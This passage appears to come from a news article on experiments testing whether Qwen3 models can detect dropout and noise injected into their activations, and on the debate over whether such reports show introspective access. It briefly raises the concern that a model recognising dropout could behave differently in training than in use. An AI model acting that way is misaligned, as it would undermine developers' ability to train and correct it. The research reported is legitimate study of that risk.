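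The models could also learn from labelled examples in the prompt. With nine examples of each perturbation, Qwen3-32B averaged more than 70%. Differences in strength between the noise and the dropout probably helped. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-14B scored 96% when the noise was strongest and the dropout weakest, but 73% when both were strongest. Fornasiere and colleagues see a possible safety concern. Engineers use dropout mainly in training, so a model that recognised it could behave differently in training and in use.

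Researchers disagree about whether such reports show access to internal states. In earlier experiments, researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model to name the concept. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes do this. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Comsa and Shanahan, Hahami and colleagues, and Lederman and Mahowald in the debate over how to interpret these results. One difficulty is that a vector for "bread" may make the word "bread" more likely whatever the question, so the model could answer correctly without recognising the change. Dropout and Gaussian noise avoid this problem because they do not point towards any particular concept.

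Another possible explanation is that perturbed activations affect later layers as garbled text would, and the model picks out the sentence as it would one full of typing errors. It would then infer the change from the effect on the text, without representing it as a change to its activations. To test this, a researcher could leave the activations alone, misspell words in one sentence and ask the same question. If the model called the misspelt sentence "perturbed" just as often, its answers would be weak evidence of access to internal states.
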